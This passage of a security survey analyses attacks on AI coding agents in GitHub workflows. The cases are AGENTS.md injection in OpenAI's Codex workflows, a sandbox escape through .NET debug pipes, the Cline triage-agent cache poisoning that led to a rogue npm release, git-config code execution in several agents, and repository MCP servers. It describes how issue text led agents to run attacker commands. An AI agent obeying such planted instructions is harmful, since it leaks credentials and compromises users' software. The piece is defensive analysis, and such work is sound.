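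Lisichkin matched the account name in the public logs to the script's naming formula, which showed that Google had used the script. A member of Google's bounty team confirmed the permission. The demonstration again used a test copy with a relaxed system prompt. Google said the project was a sandbox created only for Gemini CLI's triage automation, so the damage there would probably have been small. But Google's documentation also directed other organisations to the script, and some may have run it in projects that hold real systems.

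Lisichkin reported the problem on 11 June, and Google had made the main changes by 17 June. It tightened the tool restrictions and added the credentials file to a list of files Gemini ignores. That list may not stop a shell command from reading the file, so protecting it probably still depends on the tool restrictions. Google also changed the script so that the service account can create tokens only for itself, which limits the damage even if an attacker gets the file. The new script doesn't change permissions that an older version already granted, so organisations that ran the older version have to remove the wider role themselves.

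## OpenAI Codex's repository workflows: one step writes what the next step obeys

In the workflows of OpenAI's `openai/codex` repository, an agent could leave a file of instructions on disk, and the next agent to start there would load it. Meged presented this flaw alongside those in Claude Code and Gemini CLI. In November 2026, the security company Depi described a longer attack on the same repository that starts from the workflow that labels new issues.

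### Two searches in one workspace

When somebody opens an issue in `openai/codex`, a workflow uses Codex to look for earlier reports of the same problem and posts a comment listing them. The workflow originally ran Codex once per issue. On 13 February 2026, OpenAI merged *Improve GitHub issue deduplication reliability by introducing a stage…*, which allowed a second run. The first run compared the new issue with up to 1,000 recent ones, open or closed. If it found nothing usable, a fallback run searched only open issues.

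Both searches were steps of one job, so they shared a machine and a workspace. Each time Codex starts, it loads any `AGENTS.md` file in the workspace as project instructions. NVIDIA, whose red team has studied this file as an attack route, notes that agents are designed to treat its contents as trusted context.

A short script ran between the two searches. It checked that the broad search had returned JSON, a standard format for structured text, containing a list of issues. It then removed duplicates and the new issue's own number, and kept at most five entries. It didn't check that the entries were numbers.

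But the fallback search never received that answer, which the workflow used only to decide whether a fallback was necessary and to write the final comment. The fallback search did inherit the workspace, which nothing checked. According to Witts, an attacker could put malicious instructions in `AGENTS.md` during the first run of Codex, and the fallback run would load them as trusted. The attacker could also trigger the fallback by having the first run return an empty list of duplicates, which was a valid answer.

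The script confirmed that the broad search's answer was well formed (*P*). But starting Codex again in the same directory was safe only if the earlier run had left nothing there that Codex would follow (*Q*). No check of the answer could have confirmed that, because the run produced the file separately from the answer.

### How an agent "without tools" could write a file

One account of Meged's talk says the phase that read the stranger's issue had no tools, which probably means that it had no way to act on GitHub. With no tools at all, the model could only have returned text, and the attack would have been impossible. The February workflow also sets no limit on Codex's tools, and its prompt refers Codex to two JSON files in the working directory, which Codex couldn't have opened without a tool.

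The workflow doesn't set a sandbox mode either, so the default in OpenAI's action applied. Meged's result implies that this default let Codex write to the workspace. *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection* (2026), a guide published in May, explains that in a writable workspace, Codex's sandbox keeps the `.codex` and `.agents` directories read-only but leaves `AGENTS.md` writable. OpenAI may have left that file writable because programmers often have an agent draft or update it.

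OpenAI had already recognised the same danger in git hooks, the commands that git runs at set moments. If an agent could write a hook from inside the sandbox, git would run it outside the sandbox the next time the user made a commit, so Codex's sandbox protects hooks. An instruction file has a similar delayed effect, but it works through a model, which may not follow it.

Other programs can also write to `AGENTS.md`. NVIDIA's team built a test Go project with a malicious library that altered the file during the build. *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection* lists comparable build and installation scripts for Python, Node, Ruby and Rust. The duplicate search wasn't exposed to this because it built no code, but a job that compiles a project before starting Codex would be, even if it ran only one agent.

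### What the hijacked search could do

Witts calls the second run "more privileged", and another account says it held a GitHub token for applying labels. In the February workflow, however, both searches had the same settings and ran in a job whose workflow token could only read the repository's code, which is public. A separate job with no agent had permission to write to issues and posted the comment. Meged may have attacked a different version, or the accounts may have simplified the design.

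This affects how serious the flaw was. In the design that the accounts describe, the agent with the token acts on a checked classification, so a stranger can use `AGENTS.md` to bypass the check and influence an agent whose token can change issues. In the February workflow, the fallback search read the stranger's issue anyway, so an attacker could try to manipulate it directly through the issue. Planting instructions in `AGENTS.md` would have made success more likely, because a model tends to give a project's instructions more weight than a bug report, but it wouldn't have given the attacker much more authority. A hijacked search could still have put false duplicates, or other text, into a comment from OpenAI's own automation.

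Security Arsenal's *Claude Code & Gemini CLI Prompt-Injection Attack* (2026) draws a similar distinction, reporting code execution on the runners for Anthropic's and Google's repositories but only a hijack of the "next scheduled agent run" at OpenAI. "Scheduled" is misleading, since this workflow starts when somebody opens or labels an issue. Underhill's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (2026) calls the injection persistent, but the workflow used GitHub's own runners, which last for one job. The planted file could therefore affect the fallback search for the same issue but not the run for the next issue.

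### Separate jobs and a read-only sandbox

On 1 March, 16 days after introducing the fallback search, OpenAI moved it into its own job. In the version of OpenAI's *Issue Deduplicator* from later that month, each search runs on a new machine with a fresh checkout of the repository. Any changes the broad search makes to `AGENTS.md` are lost with its runner, and the fallback search gets the version committed to the repository. The broad search now influences the fallback search only by determining whether it runs.

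A second checkout within the same job would have been a weaker fix. It could have restored `AGENTS.md`, but the two searches would still have shared a home directory, a temporary directory and any process still running from the earlier search.

Witts presents the split as OpenAI's response to Meged, but a comment in the workflow gives a different reason, that the broad search "may drop sudo on the runner". Sudo is the Linux command for acting as administrator. OpenAI's action can remove the right to use it from the account that runs Codex for the rest of the job, and the fallback step evidently needed that right. This security measure had apparently broken the fallback search, and the split that repaired it also happened to close Meged's channel. OpenAI may have had both reasons. But if the fallback often failed for lack of sudo, those runs had no second agent to hijack, and the February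 workflow was harder to exploit than the press accounts suggest.

OpenAI also made the sandbox read-only, according to one account of the talk, though the March workflow didn't yet include this setting. A read-only sandbox stops the broad search from writing `AGENTS.md`, and the search still works because finding duplicates only requires reading. Either measure alone would have closed the channel. With both in place, a developer could merge the jobs again to save time, or make the workspace writable for a new feature, without immediately bringing the flaw back.

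These changes protect only OpenAI's repository. Underhill reports that OpenAI documented `AGENTS.md` as an untrusted input, and that the researchers warned that similar workflows elsewhere may still be vulnerable. According to another account, OpenAI also added the file to the sandbox's protected files, which would help the many users who never read the documentation. In May, *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection* still told users to add that protection themselves.

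### From an issue label to the runner's memory

On 11 November, Depi published an attack on the repository's issue labeller. The researchers, Pierre Martin and Garance de la Brosse, write under the names Worty and Madder. Worty and Madder (2026) say in *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* that Depi's scanner flagged the workflow, and that customers who saw the warning took it for a false alarm. Depi sells the scanner, so this account also promotes its product.

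According to OpenAI, the labeller ran on every new issue. *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента* (Antipov, 2026), a report for the Russian news site SecurityLab, explains that the workflow put the issue's title and body directly into the prompt and let any GitHub user start the agent. In Depi's tests, an issue got Codex to run shell commands that the researchers had disguised by compression and encoding. This was ordinary prompt injection, which the sandbox was meant to contain.

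Guan and Lisichkin had both used an agent's shell to read the environment of another process. Codex's sandbox should prevent that, because it restricts the files, processes and network connections that a command can reach. Depi got around the sandbox using a debugging interface in the runner's software.

GitHub's runner program uses .NET, Microsoft's programming platform. CoreCLR, the part of .NET that executes programs, lets programmers inspect a program while it runs. To allow this, it creates named pipes in `/tmp`, the directory that programs on a Linux machine share for temporary files. A named pipe looks like a file but passes data from one process to another. A debugger can use these pipes to send requests to CoreCLR, including requests for the contents of the program's memory.

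In Depi's tests, commands inside the sandbox could use these pipes because the sandbox's block on ordinary network connections didn't cover pipes in a directory. The commands didn't need to open the runner's memory themselves, because CoreCLR read it for them.

The sandbox therefore prevented Codex's commands from making ordinary connections or inspecting the runner's processes directly (*P*). The job's secrets were safe only if no process outside the sandbox would inspect those processes for the agent (*Q*). CoreCLR was a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. It trusts any process that can open the pipe, which is reasonable on a programmer's computer, where that process normally belongs to the person doing the debugging, but on a runner the process may be carrying out a stranger's instructions.

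Depi extracted the workflow token and `ACTIONS_RUNTIME_TOKEN` from the process that runs the job. The runner uses `ACTIONS_RUNTIME_TOKEN` for GitHub's internal services, such as the cache. As in the Claude Code and Copilot cases, neither token was in the agent's own environment.

### From the runner to a release

Antipov describes how an attacker could have continued from there by using the stolen credentials to poison a cache, the technique at the centre of the Cline case. A more privileged workflow that builds and tests Codex would restore the altered files and run one of them during its tests. The attacker would then create a fake Codex release. When a maintainer deleted it, the deletion would start a workflow prepared by the attacker, which could obtain an identity token.

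The npm registry, which distributes the `@openai/codex` package, has a feature called trusted publishing that accepts an identity token instead of a stored password. This token also can't show that a maintainer decided to publish. An attacker who controlled the right workflow might have been able to release an altered version of a package that developers download millions of times a month.

The evidence gets weaker as the chain goes on.

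| Step | What it depends on | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Codex runs a stranger's commands | The model follows the text of an issue | Depi did this in its own test environment |
| The commands get credentials from the runner's memory | The sandbox leaves the debugging pipes usable | Depi did this with a looser sandbox setting than OpenAI's |
| A build workflow runs the attacker's file | GitHub accepts the altered cache, and the workflow restores it | Antipov describes the route but no run against OpenAI's repository |
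| npm accepts an altered package | A maintainer deletes the fake release | Depi did not confirm a malicious release |

Worty and Madder write that the flaw "allowed us to gain control over the publishing pipeline" for the real package, "not a test environment". That claim is stronger than the evidence Antipov reports, and elsewhere they call the chain a potential path to compromising the package. Antipov concludes that nobody has proved the whole chain against OpenAI's original configuration, and found no confirmation that anyone had infected the official package.

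The sandbox setting is the most important difference between Depi's tests and OpenAI's repository. Depi tested the escape in `workspace-write` mode, while OpenAI's public workflow used `read-only`. A debugger has to write its requests into a pipe, so a sandbox that forbids writing might have stopped the attack. But Linux doesn't always treat a pipe like an ordinary file, so a rule against changing files may not cover it. Someone would have to repeat the test in read-only mode to find out.

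The cache step is uncertain too. GitHub restricted cache writes in June, so whether the step would work depends on the date and the workflow's permissions. Worty and Madder wrote in November that they had started working together six months earlier and that this was their first joint operation, so the restriction may have arrived while they were still working on it.

The last step also needs a person to act. A maintainer who found an unexplained release might well delete it, which would give the attacker a fair chance, but the maintainer would also have a reason to investigate.

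### A model call without command tools

Depi reported the flaw to OpenAI through the bug-bounty platform Bugcrowd. OpenAI replaced the labeller's agent with a call to its Responses API, which sends a prompt to a model and returns the reply, and gave the model no tools for running commands.

A stranger can still write an issue that misleads the model, and the issue may get the wrong label. But the model can no longer run commands, so an attacker has no process inside the sandbox from which to reach the debugging pipes. The fix works even if the model follows every hostile instruction, as long as the code that applies the labels treats the model's reply as data and accepts only labels from a fixed list.

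Labelling suits this design because the model needs to read only one issue. The duplicate search is harder to convert because its broad search could cover 1,000 issues with up to 4,000 characters of body text each, and up to 4 million characters is a lot to put into one prompt. Codex could instead search the text with tools. A project could avoid most of this difficulty by having ordinary software pick a few dozen likely matches and sending only those to the model, though it would miss any duplicate the software didn't pick.

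OpenAI's change removed the agent from the labeller but didn't alter the debugging interface in GitHub's runner software. Antipov says that Codex users need no separate fix, which is right for people who install the package, since nobody is known to have tampered with it. But unless OpenAI or GitHub has also closed the route through `/tmp`, projects that run Codex on strangers' issues in a writable workspace resemble Depi's test environment more closely than OpenAI's repository did. These projects could use a read-only sandbox, give the sandbox its own temporary directory, or turn off .NET's debugging interface on the runner.

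By mid-November, OpenAI had paid Depi an initial $1,000 and was still deciding on the final amount. Neither Depi's chain nor Meged's Codex finding has a CVE, although OpenAI has three CVEs for flaws involving git helper programs in Codex itself. Both fixes changed workflow files in one repository, so updating Codex would not fix a project that had copied either workflow.

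## Cline: a triage agent, a shared cache and an unauthorised release

Poisoning a cache was one of the unproven steps in Depi's attack on Codex. Months earlier, an outsider had probably used the same technique against Cline, an open-source coding agent available as an editor extension or a command-line program. On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen token to publish an altered version of the command-line program. *Clinejection*, by the security researcher Adnan Khan (2026), had described the underlying flaw eight days earlier.

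### A workflow anyone could start

Cline's maintainers added an issue triage agent to their repository on 21 December 2025, using Claude Code Action. The setup had a weakness that Daelman's *PromptPwnd* had already described in pipelines running agents from several vendors. BeyondMachines' *PromptPwnd* (2025), an advisory based on that research, came out on 6 December.

Cline's workflow let any GitHub user start the agent. It put the issue's title into the prompt and approved eight tools, including an unrestricted shell. The workflow's token was more limited, with permission to read the code and write to issues, and the only other secret in the job was the Anthropic API key.

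Khan tested the workflow in a copy of the repository, using an issue title containing an instruction for Claude to install a helper package. Claude complied in every attempt, though Khan doesn't say how many there were. The package's installation script ran on the runner before Claude had a chance to inspect it. The package's address named Cline's own repository but led to a commit in a fork. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains that GitHub makes a fork's commits reachable through the original repository's address, so Claude had some reason to think the package was Cline's.

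Up to this point, the attack was ordinary prompt injection. Cline had approved every shell command, so running this one was not a harness error. The trust handoff happened later, in the cache.

### A matching name on unknown files

The nightly release job published test versions of Cline at about 2 a.m. UTC. To save time, it restored `node_modules`, the directory of downloaded packages, from the cache. The cache key combined the runner's operating system with a hash of `package-lock.json`, the file that lists the exact packages the project needs. A comment in the workflow reads "only reuse if package-lock.json exactly matches".

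That comment describes the key correctly, but `package-lock.json` is public, so anyone could work out the key and, with a job that could write to the cache, save other files under it. A matching key showed that the entry's name fitted the current dependency list (*P*), but a job that held publishing tokens could safely use the files only if a trusted job had saved them (*Q*).

The triage job could also save cache entries, because it ran on the same branch. Khan points out that a job could write to the cache even if its workflow file never mentioned caching. Willison (2026) writes that both of Cline's workflows used the same key to store their packages. Khan and Cline instead describe a shared cache scope, which is harder to notice because the triage file would contain no caching step and the attacker's code would choose the release job's key itself.

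GitHub does not let a job change an existing cache entry, and deleting one requires the `actions: write` permission, which the triage token lacked. But GitHub itself deletes the least recently used entries when a repository's caches exceed 10 GB. An attacker could therefore fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the genuine entry, then save a new one under the same name.

How fast this works depends on how often GitHub clears old entries. GitHub's *New date for enforcement of cache eviction policy* (2025) said that GitHub cleared them every 24 hours and would start doing so every hour in November. Khan says deletion became immediate on 20 November, and Cline also calls it immediate, but GitHub (2025), announcing larger paid caches that day, said only that it was automatic. Hourly deletion would still have been frequent enough for an attacker who could keep a job running or open another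 issue, while daily deletion would have required much more careful timing.

After restoring the cache, the release job ran `npm ci`, which normally deletes any existing `node_modules` directory before installing packages, so altered packages from the cache might never have run. But Khan's demonstration tool, Cacheract, doesn't depend on those packages. It replaces part of GitHub's checkout action on the runner, and the altered part runs when the job cleans up. The maintainers had meant to cache only packages, but restoring the entry could change other software that the job would run.

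### From a nightly token to a production release

Cline's production release job did not use the cache. Cline also told Khan that production releases needed a maintainer's approval, which had reduced the exposure. But the approval requirement applied only to Cline's own workflow, so someone with a publishing token could publish directly to the registry.

The nightly job held tokens for Microsoft's VS Code Marketplace, its open alternative Open VSX, and npm. The two extension registries tie each token to a publisher, and Cline released its nightly and production extensions under one publisher. npm can restrict a token to one package, but Cline used the same package for both kinds of release. Anyone with any of these tokens could therefore publish a production version. Khan recommended separate publishers and packages for nightly releases, so that someone with a stolen nightly token could publish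 only to people who had chosen to test unfinished software.

### Cline's choices and the defaults around them

The full attack needed six conditions, and Cline had created only some of them.

| Condition | Origin |
|---|---|
| Any GitHub user can start the agent | Cline's setting, which also appeared in Anthropic's example triage workflow |
| The agent can run any shell command | Cline's setting |
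| The triage job can write to the default branch's cache | GitHub's default at the time |
| New cache entries push out old ones above 10 GB | GitHub's default |
| The nightly release job restores cached files | Cline's workflow |
| A nightly token can publish production versions | The registries' token rules and Cline's shared publisher and package |

Cline's worst choice was to give the triage agent an unrestricted shell. According to Anthropic's *Capabilities and Limitations* (2025), Claude cannot run arbitrary shell commands through the action unless the workflow allows them. Without a shell, a stranger would have needed another flaw to run code on the runner and reach the cache.

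Responsibility for opening the agent to everyone is more divided. Anthropic warned against the setting, but RyotaK found that it also used the setting in an example workflow with the same access to code and issues that Cline granted. Nobody has established that Cline copied the example. Anthropic also described the setting as designed for workflows whose "permission scope" already restricted what users could do, and Cline's token came close to that description. But the permissions in a workflow file did not control writing to the cache, so a maintainer could follow the advice about tokens and still leave attackers able to write to the cache.

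### A private report and a public test

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting system and by email, then wrote to a Cline developer on 8 January, to the chief executive on 18 January and to the company again on 7 February. The only reply was an apparently automated message with a ticket number.

Khan had tested the attack in a copy of the repository, and both the copy and the test issues were public. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) searched an archive of public GitHub activity and recovered an issue that someone had since deleted from Cline's real repository. An account called `glthub-actions`, with a lower-case L in place of the i in "github", had opened the issue on 28 January. The issue's title closely followed the text of Khan's tests. The account closed the issue about five minutes later, renamed it "user error",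 and opened and closed several more by 31 January. Khan told Bargury that the account belonged to somebody else.

The attempt came 12 days before Khan's article, so the article can't have prompted it. The public test repository probably did. Cline had not responded, which left the workflow running for almost four weeks after the first report.

From 31 January to 3 February, several of Cline's nightly jobs failed when the checkout action's clean-up step stopped without printing anything. Khan recognised this as typical of Cacheract when its altered file is incompatible with the runner. The failures are good evidence that someone had poisoned the cache, but weaker evidence of theft, because the attacker's code had apparently malfunctioned in those runs.

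### The token that stayed active

Khan published on 9 February. Within 30 minutes, Cline had removed the triage workflow and begun replacing its publishing tokens. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the company replaced the tokens for the two extension registries correctly but deleted the wrong npm token. It then checked the organisation's token page on npm, which showed no active tokens even though the exposed token was still active.

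This check failed in much the same way as the harness checks in earlier cases. Cline saw that one page listed no tokens and concluded that no stolen token could still be used to publish. Trying to log in with the old token would have tested this directly.

On 10 February, an anonymous sender emailed Khan claiming to have working npm and Open VSX credentials for Cline, and Khan forwarded the information to the company. Cline replied the next day that it had replaced all its publishing tokens and that the old ones were no longer valid. It corrected this statement on 17 February, after the npm token had been used, and told Khan it should have investigated the warning more carefully.

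### Version 2.3.0

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, somebody used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. Apart from the version number, the only change was an added instruction that npm runs after installing the package. This instruction installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can run commands and read files on its user's computer. The program itself was identical to version 2.2.3, according to OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), which reproduces the official advisory.

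StepSecurity, a company that sells monitoring for build pipelines, flagged the release 14 minutes later. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) explains that earlier releases had come from GitHub's automation with a signed record of how they were built, but version 2.3.0 came from an ordinary npm user account and had no such record. *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026) adds that Cline had turned on trusted publishing, a safer method, but had apparently not turned off publishing with stored tokens, so a release could still be published the old way.

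Cline released version 2.4.0 at 11:23 a.m. and deprecated 2.3.0 seven minutes later, about eight hours after 2.3.0 appeared. Deprecated npm packages remain available with a warning, and Plate could still download 2.3.0. New installations were safe mainly because npm installed 2.4.0 by default.

The release did much less harm than it could have. Likhith warns that OpenClaw's background service could give an attacker a lasting foothold, but Plate found that the altered package neither installed nor started that service. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. The official advisory rates the incident as low severity, while Bargury argues that it should have the highest rating. The advisory seems to rate the effect of installing OpenClaw, which was harmless as delivered. Bargury seems to rate what was possible, since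 an attacker with the same token could have made npm run almost any program on the same machines.

The usual figure of 4,000 affected machines comes from Likhith, who counted about 4,000 downloads. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) repeats a headline from the company grith.ai that replaced downloads with machines, although the text quoted below it also gives downloads. The number of machines could be lower, because one machine can download a package several times and some downloads come from build jobs and security scanners. It could also be higher, because a company's internal mirror can download a package once and pass it to many machines. Plate counted 418,545 downloads of all versions over 30 days, or about 4,650 in an average eight hours, so 4,000 is close to the package's normal traffic. Nobody has published a count of the machines on which OpenClaw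 was installed.

### How the token probably got out

Cline confirms that an outsider published version 2.3.0 with an npm token that the flaw had exposed. Its post-mortem explains how an attacker could have stolen the token through the cache, but doesn't say that this attacker did so. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed the method, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says only that the actor "reportedly" used the triage workflow and the cache. The Hacker News, however, describes Khan's attack chain and says that "this is exactly what happened".

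Snyk, which has a security partnership with Cline, writes that the attacker exploited the flaw eight days after Khan's article. The attacker published the package that day, but Cline had already removed the workflow, so if the token leaked through the triage agent, it must have leaked by 9 February.

Bargury attributes both the theft and the release to the account `glthub-actions` with high confidence. The archive supports the attribution of the theft well, since it shows the hostile issue and its link to a package in the account's fork. But the account had deleted the script that the package would run, and Bargury couldn't recover it. Bargury also dates the theft to the minute the issue was opened, but the triage job held no publishing tokens then, so an attacker would have had to wait for a nightly job to restore the poisoned files.

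No public evidence connects the account to the npm release 20 days later. A second person could have used the same flaw, or the first could have passed the token on. The cache is still the most likely route, given the hostile issue, the strange failures that followed within days, and the npm token in the nightly workflow. Bargury thinks the person behind the account was a bug-bounty hunter, because the account had just tested a New Relic repository set up for them. The harmless package fits that theory, although publishing it to Cline's users went well beyond a normal test.

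### Cline's repairs and audit

Cline removed the triage agent and says that any replacement will have read-only tools and no shell. It also stopped using caches in every workflow that handles publishing credentials. OWASP's *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* recommends the same for release workflows. Even if an attacker compromises another job on the default branch, they can no longer use the cache to reach the workflows that publish Cline. GitHub introduced its own limits on cache writing four months later, in June.

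Cline then checked the releases from the whole period of exposure. It compared the npm packages with the source code file by file and found no unauthorised version other than 2.3.0. For the editor extensions, it matched each version to a tag in the repository and an authorised workflow run. This check would reveal an extension that a thief had published directly, but not one altered by poisoned files during an authorised run. There is no sign that this happened, and Cacheract's code runs at the end of a job, after the extension has been published. Comparing the extensions file by file, as Cline did with the npm packages, would have shown whether any had been altered.

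Cline now publishes to npm only with identity tokens, so there is no stored npm token to steal, and each version carries a signed record of the run that built it. But if an attacker's code ran inside the release job, it might be able to request an identity token and publish an altered package with a valid record. Cline therefore still needs to keep untrusted files out of that job.

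## Repository settings and plugins that run outside the sandbox

The attack on Cline's triage agent required the model to obey a stranger's text, but the eight flaws that Manifold Security published in September 2026 did not depend on a model. A coding agent's harness ran a routine git command in a repository, and git then started a program named in the repository's own settings. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) lists seven affected command-line agents: Claude Code (two flaws), Codex, Cursor, goose, Grok Build, Hermes Agent and Qwen Code. Manifold called the group GitSpawn and said it had found the same pattern in other agents.

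### A read-only command that starts a program

When an agent starts in a repository, the harness usually runs a few git commands in the background to find out which branch is checked out and which files have changed. The model doesn't propose these commands, so the harness doesn't apply its tool-call checks to them.

Git's `core.fsmonitor` setting names a helper program that speeds up the search for changed files, which can be slow in a large repository. Git reads the setting from `.git/config`, a file inside the repository's folder, and starts the helper during commands such as `git status` and `git diff`. Whoever wrote that file could choose a program that ran outside the sandbox, with all the privileges of the agent's user and without an approval prompt.

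The harness correctly classified `git status` as a read command, but running it in an unfamiliar folder was safe only if nothing in the folder's settings made git start another program. Git treats `.git/config` as the user's own configuration.

Researchers have known about this since at least 2022. *Git honours embedded bare repos, and exploitation via core.fsmonitor* describes an initial belief that git was working as designed and that any tool running it on an untrusted repository was the vulnerable part. Git's security team seemed to agree. That leaves the harness to protect the user. Visual Studio Code and JetBrains' editors had already corrected the same mistake around the end of 2021.

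The table shows the status when Manifold retested on 1 September. It combines The Hacker News' report with the disclosure record in *A Git Config Key Ran Code in Seven Coding Agents*, a post by grith, which sells a security proxy for agents. Cursor had also shipped a fix by then.

| Agent | When the helper ran | Vendor's response | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, at startup | Before the user accepted the trust prompt | Duplicate of a report from the same day | Fixed by 2.1.196 |
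| Claude Code, `ultrareview` command | When that command ran git | Duplicate of an internal ticket | Unpatched in 2.1.252 |
| Codex | While collecting facts about the repository | Published CVEs | Fixed in 0.131.0 (command line) |
| goose, `review` command | Before any contact with the model | Acknowledged | Fixed in 1.44.0 |
| Grok Build | At the first keystroke | Duplicate of an earlier report | Unpatched in 1.0.13 |
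| Hermes Agent | Before the user accepted the trust prompt | No triage | Unpatched in 0.21.0 |
| Qwen Code | Before the user had logged in | Accepted | Unpatched in 0.22.3 |

Anthropic took about three days to fix the startup flaw. The flaws in Grok Build and the `ultrareview` command were still open about seven weeks after Manifold reported them, so marking a report as a duplicate did not mean a fix was close. OSV's *CVE-2026-72718* (2026), the record for goose, explains that the git process was outside the agent's tool permissions, so an operator could have forbidden every tool and still run the attacker's program.

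### How the folder has to arrive

An ordinary `git clone` copies a project's files and history but writes a new `.git/config`, so the hostile setting isn't copied. Fetching and pulling don't copy it either. The victim has to receive the repository as a folder with its `.git` directory already inside. In Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack*, Manifold lists a zip file, a shared drive, a sync folder and a USB stick as examples. Colleagues and consultants do exchange code in these ways, but they give an attacker far fewer opportunities than a public issue does.

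Most build pipelines also avoid this, because GitHub's checkout step gets a pull request's files through git. A job could still be exposed if it unpacked an outsider's archive, or restored a cache containing a whole repository folder, and then started an agent there.

An older way around the limit is to put a bare repository, which has no working copy of its files, in a subfolder as ordinary files, which a clone will copy. Git 2.38 introduced an optional setting in October 2022 that refuses such repositories. People often recommend it against GitSpawn, but grith found that it didn't help when a normal repository arrived with a hostile configuration. In grith's test, overriding `core.fsmonitor` with an empty value on each git command did help. Although grith has a product to sell, the test is simple and others can repeat it.

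Rapid7's *CVE-2026-40068* describes a flaw in how Claude Code versions 2.1.63 to 2.1.83 checked whether a folder was trusted. Git lets a project have several working copies, called worktrees, and a small file links each one to the main repository. Claude Code used that file without verifying it. After an ordinary clone, a hostile repository could therefore be treated as part of a folder the user had already trusted, and Claude Code would run the repository's hooks without showing the trust dialog. The attacker had to know or guess the trusted folder's path. Anthropic fixed the flaw in 2.1.84.

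Manifold found the other flaw in the worktree feature of Cursor's command-line agent. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification*, a cloned repository could run a command before the trust prompt, and outside the sandbox even when the sandbox was on. Cursor fixed the pre-trust behaviour three days after the report. It then closed the report as "informative", a label for reports with no security impact, and published no advisory.

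### Three git settings in Codex

OpenAI published three CVEs for this type of flaw in Codex on the day of Manifold's disclosure, and credited three unrelated research groups. Each CVE involves a different git setting.

OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19592* (2026) covers `core.fsmonitor` in both Codex's command-line program and its desktop application. The other two vulnerabilities affect only Codex Desktop. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19590* (2026) concerns the setting for git's hooks folder, and OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19593* (2026) concerns filters, the programs git uses to convert files before comparing or storing them. Codex Desktop could trigger a hostile filter as soon as the user opened the repository folder, without showing a trust prompt or calling the model.

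Codex's sandbox made no difference because it restricts the commands the model proposes. The harness itself started git outside the sandbox, and git's helpers also ran outside it.

Contestants at Pwn2Own, a hacking competition, found the hooks and filters flaws. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026) credits Sina Kheirkhah of Summoning Team with finding the hooks flaw, and a second Zero Day Initiative notice credits Satoki Tsuji of Ikotas Labs with finding the filters flaw. OpenAI fixed all three flaws in desktop versions beginning with 26.519, and also fixed the `core.fsmonitor` flaw in version 0.131.0 of the command-line program.

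The filter flaw has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 and the other two have 7.3, but 7.3 looks more accurate for all three. The higher score assumes an attack over the network that needs nothing from the user. According to OpenAI's description, however, the user has to open a prepared folder, just as in the other two cases.

### The same mistake in Claude Code, again

Claude Code had this problem before Manifold looked at it. In 2025, the security company Sonar found that Claude Code ran `git status` before showing the trust dialog (Nizry, *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*). Anthropic removed that command from early startup in version 2.0.34, but version 2.0.50 still ran five other git commands before the dialog.

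Nizry looked for a setting that would turn one of these into code execution. Several failed. For example, setting the pager (a program for scrolling through long output) didn't work because git starts it only in an interactive terminal. The setting that worked was for commit signatures. Git can verify these while listing commits, and the repository's settings can specify which program it uses to do so. Anthropic closed this route in version 2.0.71, in December 2025. By June 2026, in version 2.1.193, the startup code was again running a vulnerable git command before the dialog.

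The earlier fixes depended on when git ran, so any developer who later added a git command to the startup code could undo them. Overriding the dangerous settings on every git call is sturdier. grith found text in the program file of version 2.1.263 that does this by blanking `core.fsmonitor` and disabling hooks. Anthropic may therefore have closed the `ultrareview` route too, though grith didn't test that command.

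Overriding settings one by one requires knowing every setting that can start a program, and grith's list omits the one for verifying signatures. Datadog Security Labs also found a way to run code that didn't depend on git's settings. Once a user had trusted a project, the project could control the list of folders the system searches for programs, and Claude Code's background commands then ran a file from the repository instead of the real git.

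### What a user agrees to by trusting a folder

Running code before the trust dialog is plainly a bug, but vendors and researchers disagree much more about what should happen afterwards. In May 2026, Adversa AI's *TrustFall* described how Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and the Cursor and Copilot command-line agents all start programs specified in a repository once the user accepts the dialog.

MCP servers are programs that give an agent extra tools. A project can list its servers, with the commands that start them, in a file named `.mcp.json`. Claude Code has an approval prompt for these servers that is separate from the trust dialog, but the repository can contain a Claude Code settings file that approves them in advance. When the user accepts the trust dialog, the harness starts the servers with the user's full privileges, before the model has done anything.

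The code that starts MCP servers relied on the "trusted folder" label, which meant that the user had confirmed recognising or trusting the project (*P*). Starting the servers was acceptable only if the user had also agreed to run every program the project named, with access to files far outside the project (*Q*).

Adversa mainly objects to the dialog's wording. Claude Code used to warn that `.mcp.json` could run code, and offered to open the project with its servers off. Version 2.1 replaced this with a "quick safety check" that doesn't mention servers. It says Claude will be able to "read, edit, and execute files here", although a server can read files anywhere the user can. Copilot's dialog is similarly general, Cursor's warns about servers without listing them, and Gemini CLI's names each one. All four select the option to trust by default.

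Anthropic rejected the report as outside its threat model, because accepting the dialog means consenting to the project's whole configuration. OpenAI took the same position on Codex. PromptArmor's *OpenAI Codex PSA on Malicious Config Files* quotes OpenAI's reply as "End-user already accepting the risk." PromptArmor objects that Codex's dialog warns about prompt injection, when the user's answer determines whether Codex loads the project's configuration.

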